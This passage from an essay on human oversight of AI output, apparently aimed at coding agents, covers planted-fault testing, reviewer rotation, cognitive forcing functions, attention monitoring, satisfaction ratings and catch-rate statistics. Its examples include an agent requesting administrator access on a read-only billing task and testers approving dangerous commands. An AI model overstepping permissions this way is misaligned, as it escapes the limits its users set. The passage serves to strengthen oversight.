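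The signal detection model gives a rough idea of what planting faults could achieve. In the earlier example, the overseer's best catch rate fell from 80% to about 46% when the fault rate fell from 1% to 0.1%. If the employer planted enough faults to bring the fault rate back up to 1%, and the overseer took them as seriously as real ones, the best catch rate would return to 80%.

For every 1,000 real outputs, that change catches only about a third of one extra fault on average, while false alarms rise from about 5 to 50. The extra false alarms are worth it only if a missed fault is more than about 130 times as bad as a false alarm. Planting faults to change people's behaviour therefore makes sense when reviewers underestimate the stakes, or when the employer bears losses that reviewers don't. It makes less sense as a routine where mistakes do little harm. Planting a few faults to measure the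 catch rate needs less justification, because it doesn't have to change anyone's threshold.

A planted bug that the reviewer misses could reach customers, so the software has to withdraw it automatically. The planted faults also have to resemble natural ones, as Yin and colleagues warned, because an employer who always plants wildly destructive commands won't learn whether reviewers catch subtler ones. Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate how many more real faults reviewers would catch under their proposal.

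### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mackworth's clock experiment supports giving people breaks, since half an hour's rest restored detection. Breaks make most sense for someone who has to watch continuously. They would have done little to help Anthropic's testers, who approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Rotation can mean replacing the reviewer or moving the same reviewer to a different task. A new reviewer may be more alert but won't know what the user asked for. In the billing example, a replacement who hadn't seen the words "read-only" would have no reason to object to an administrator's role. Air traffic controllers lost similar information at a shift change during flight 188. A team that rotates its reviewers should therefore keep the original request and its limits on the screen, which costs very little compared with paying for extra reviewers.

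Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would give them a rest from monitoring and maintain the skill it requires. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners, so skill matters. But a few hours of practice a month may not preserve it, and nobody has established how much is enough for people who supervise coding agents.

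Two hours of unassisted work a week takes up 5% of a 40-hour week, though less of that time is lost if the person gets useful work done. A manager could reduce the lost time by choosing the practice tasks well. For example, a developer might write a small piece of security code without the agent, then compare it with the agent's version, which would both exercise the skill and provide an independent check on the agent.

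### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people before they can accept an answer automatically. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them online with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them change their answers. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they asked.

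When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion and explanation right away followed it 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and correct answers rose from 8% to 27%. People without the AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that forcing reduced people's accuracy on the questions it got right from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. Forcing is worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

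The three designs performed about equally well, and one of them only made people wait, so the results don't show that committing to an answer first is what helps. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly at the whole task, from 2% to 11% correct. Those who enjoy it less went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

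Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Professionals who have to assess a patient may already be thinking hard, and pausing can't give them knowledge that nobody has.

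*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on an AI's plans for writing tasks, with 214 participants. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental load. Asking both kinds of question seemed to add nothing and may have done harm, which suggests that more friction isn't always better.

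With a coding agent, forcing a judgement would be practical once per task, but not before each of 300 commands. Before seeing the agent's plan, the developer could write down which files and permissions the job should need. Someone who had written "read billing data, change nothing" would find it much easier to see why a request for administrator access was wrong. The automated check could use the same note. No experiment has tested this approach with coding agents, and it would fail whenever the developer didn't know in advance what the job required.

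### Monitoring the reviewer's attention

Software could also look for signs that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers take longer over complicated work, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. The software could then suggest a break or pass the next serious decision to another reviewer.

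Experience with driver monitoring suggests that people will learn to satisfy whatever the software measures. A developer who knows that fast approvals trigger a warning can open the request, look at something else for twenty seconds and then approve it. Experienced reviewers may also be fast because they are skilled. Tracking would probably also miss an effect like the warm chatbot's, which seemed to change people's judgement more than their checking.

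Monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge people's performance. Reviewers who expect this will have even more reason to pretend to be attentive. I would use these signals only to decide when to offer help, and rely on planted faults to test whether oversight works.

### Why satisfaction ratings can remove good friction

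People tend to like an interface less when it makes them stop and think. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the simpler ones. They also liked them slightly less (3.62 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale), though that gap could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

A study of 199 people may be too small to detect a gap of 0.16 points, but a company with a million users would detect it easily. If the gap is real, a company that follows its A/B tests will remove the forcing design, and users' ratings won't show that people now accept more wrong answers.

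Users can also give higher ratings to the less effective kind of friction. Ghosh and colleagues found that users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance more. A product team that asked its users which version to keep would probably have kept the less effective one.

Useful oversight doesn't always have to be unpleasant, however. The reviewers in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. A tool that showed where the AI was likely to be wrong could meet some of those wishes and help reviewers catch more errors. Explanations can work this way. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which, as the checking rule would predict, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer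 took less effort than solving the problem alone.

### What developers could change

One change would be to keep streaks, usage records and suggestions for the next task off the screen where people decide whether to approve an agent's work. The company also wouldn't judge the screen's design by how quickly people approve work or start something new. Nobody has shown that these features make reviewers miss more faults, but this is simple to test. The company would randomly give some users the plain screen, plant the same faults in the work both groups review, and compare the groups' catch rates and false alarm rates. The features could stay if both rates were the same with and without them.

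Developers could also reward models for outcomes that become known later, such as whether an approved change had to be reversed. As in the earlier example of models A and B, this favours the more accurate model only if enough of the missed faults are found. To find them without waiting for accidents, a company could have experts audit a random sample of approved work.

In that example, faults made up 7% of the outputs that users approved from model A and 14.5% of those from model B. If experts audited 500 approved outputs from each model and caught every fault, they would expect to find about 35 from A and 72 from B. A difference that large would almost certainly not be due to chance. The audit would take 250 hours at 15 minutes per output, but a company could reserve it for major releases. If the experts also missed more of B's faults, the gap would shrink, so they would need enough time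 and the original files, not just the model's summary.

The third change is to report the share of planted faults that people catch alongside satisfaction scores. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that measuring overreliance should become central to how developers build and deploy language models. They define overreliance by what people do, such as accepting a wrong output, and distinguish it from how much people trust the system. Unlike a satisfaction score, a catch rate measures that behaviour.

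### Measuring a catch rate

Suppose a company plants 100 faults in the work its reviewers see, and they catch 70. The catch rate is 70%. If each fault is an independent test, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.09

The true rate is therefore probably between 61% and 79%. The company also has to count false alarms. If the same reviewers wrongly flagged 30 of 1,000 sound outputs, their false alarm rate is 3%, give or take 1 point, and their d′ is about 2.4.

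The results may not be independent, because one careless reviewer can miss several faults. If 20 people each saw five faults, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the 100 results would give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The margin of error would grow from 9 points to about 13. Giving many reviewers one or two faults each is better than testing a few people repeatedly.

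Suppose the company tests a friendlier version of its agent on a separate group. Users like it more, but catch only 60 of 100 planted faults. Even if the faults are independent, the 10-point fall has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the company can't tell whether oversight has got worse. With 400 faults for each version and the same two catch rates, the margin shrinks to about 7 points and the fall is unlikely to be chance.

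At one planted fault per 100 outputs, 400 faults would require 40,000 outputs for each version. A small firm could not collect that many, but the maker of a popular coding agent could do so quickly by asking a few thousand users to take part. It could then weigh the result against the higher satisfaction score when deciding which version to release.
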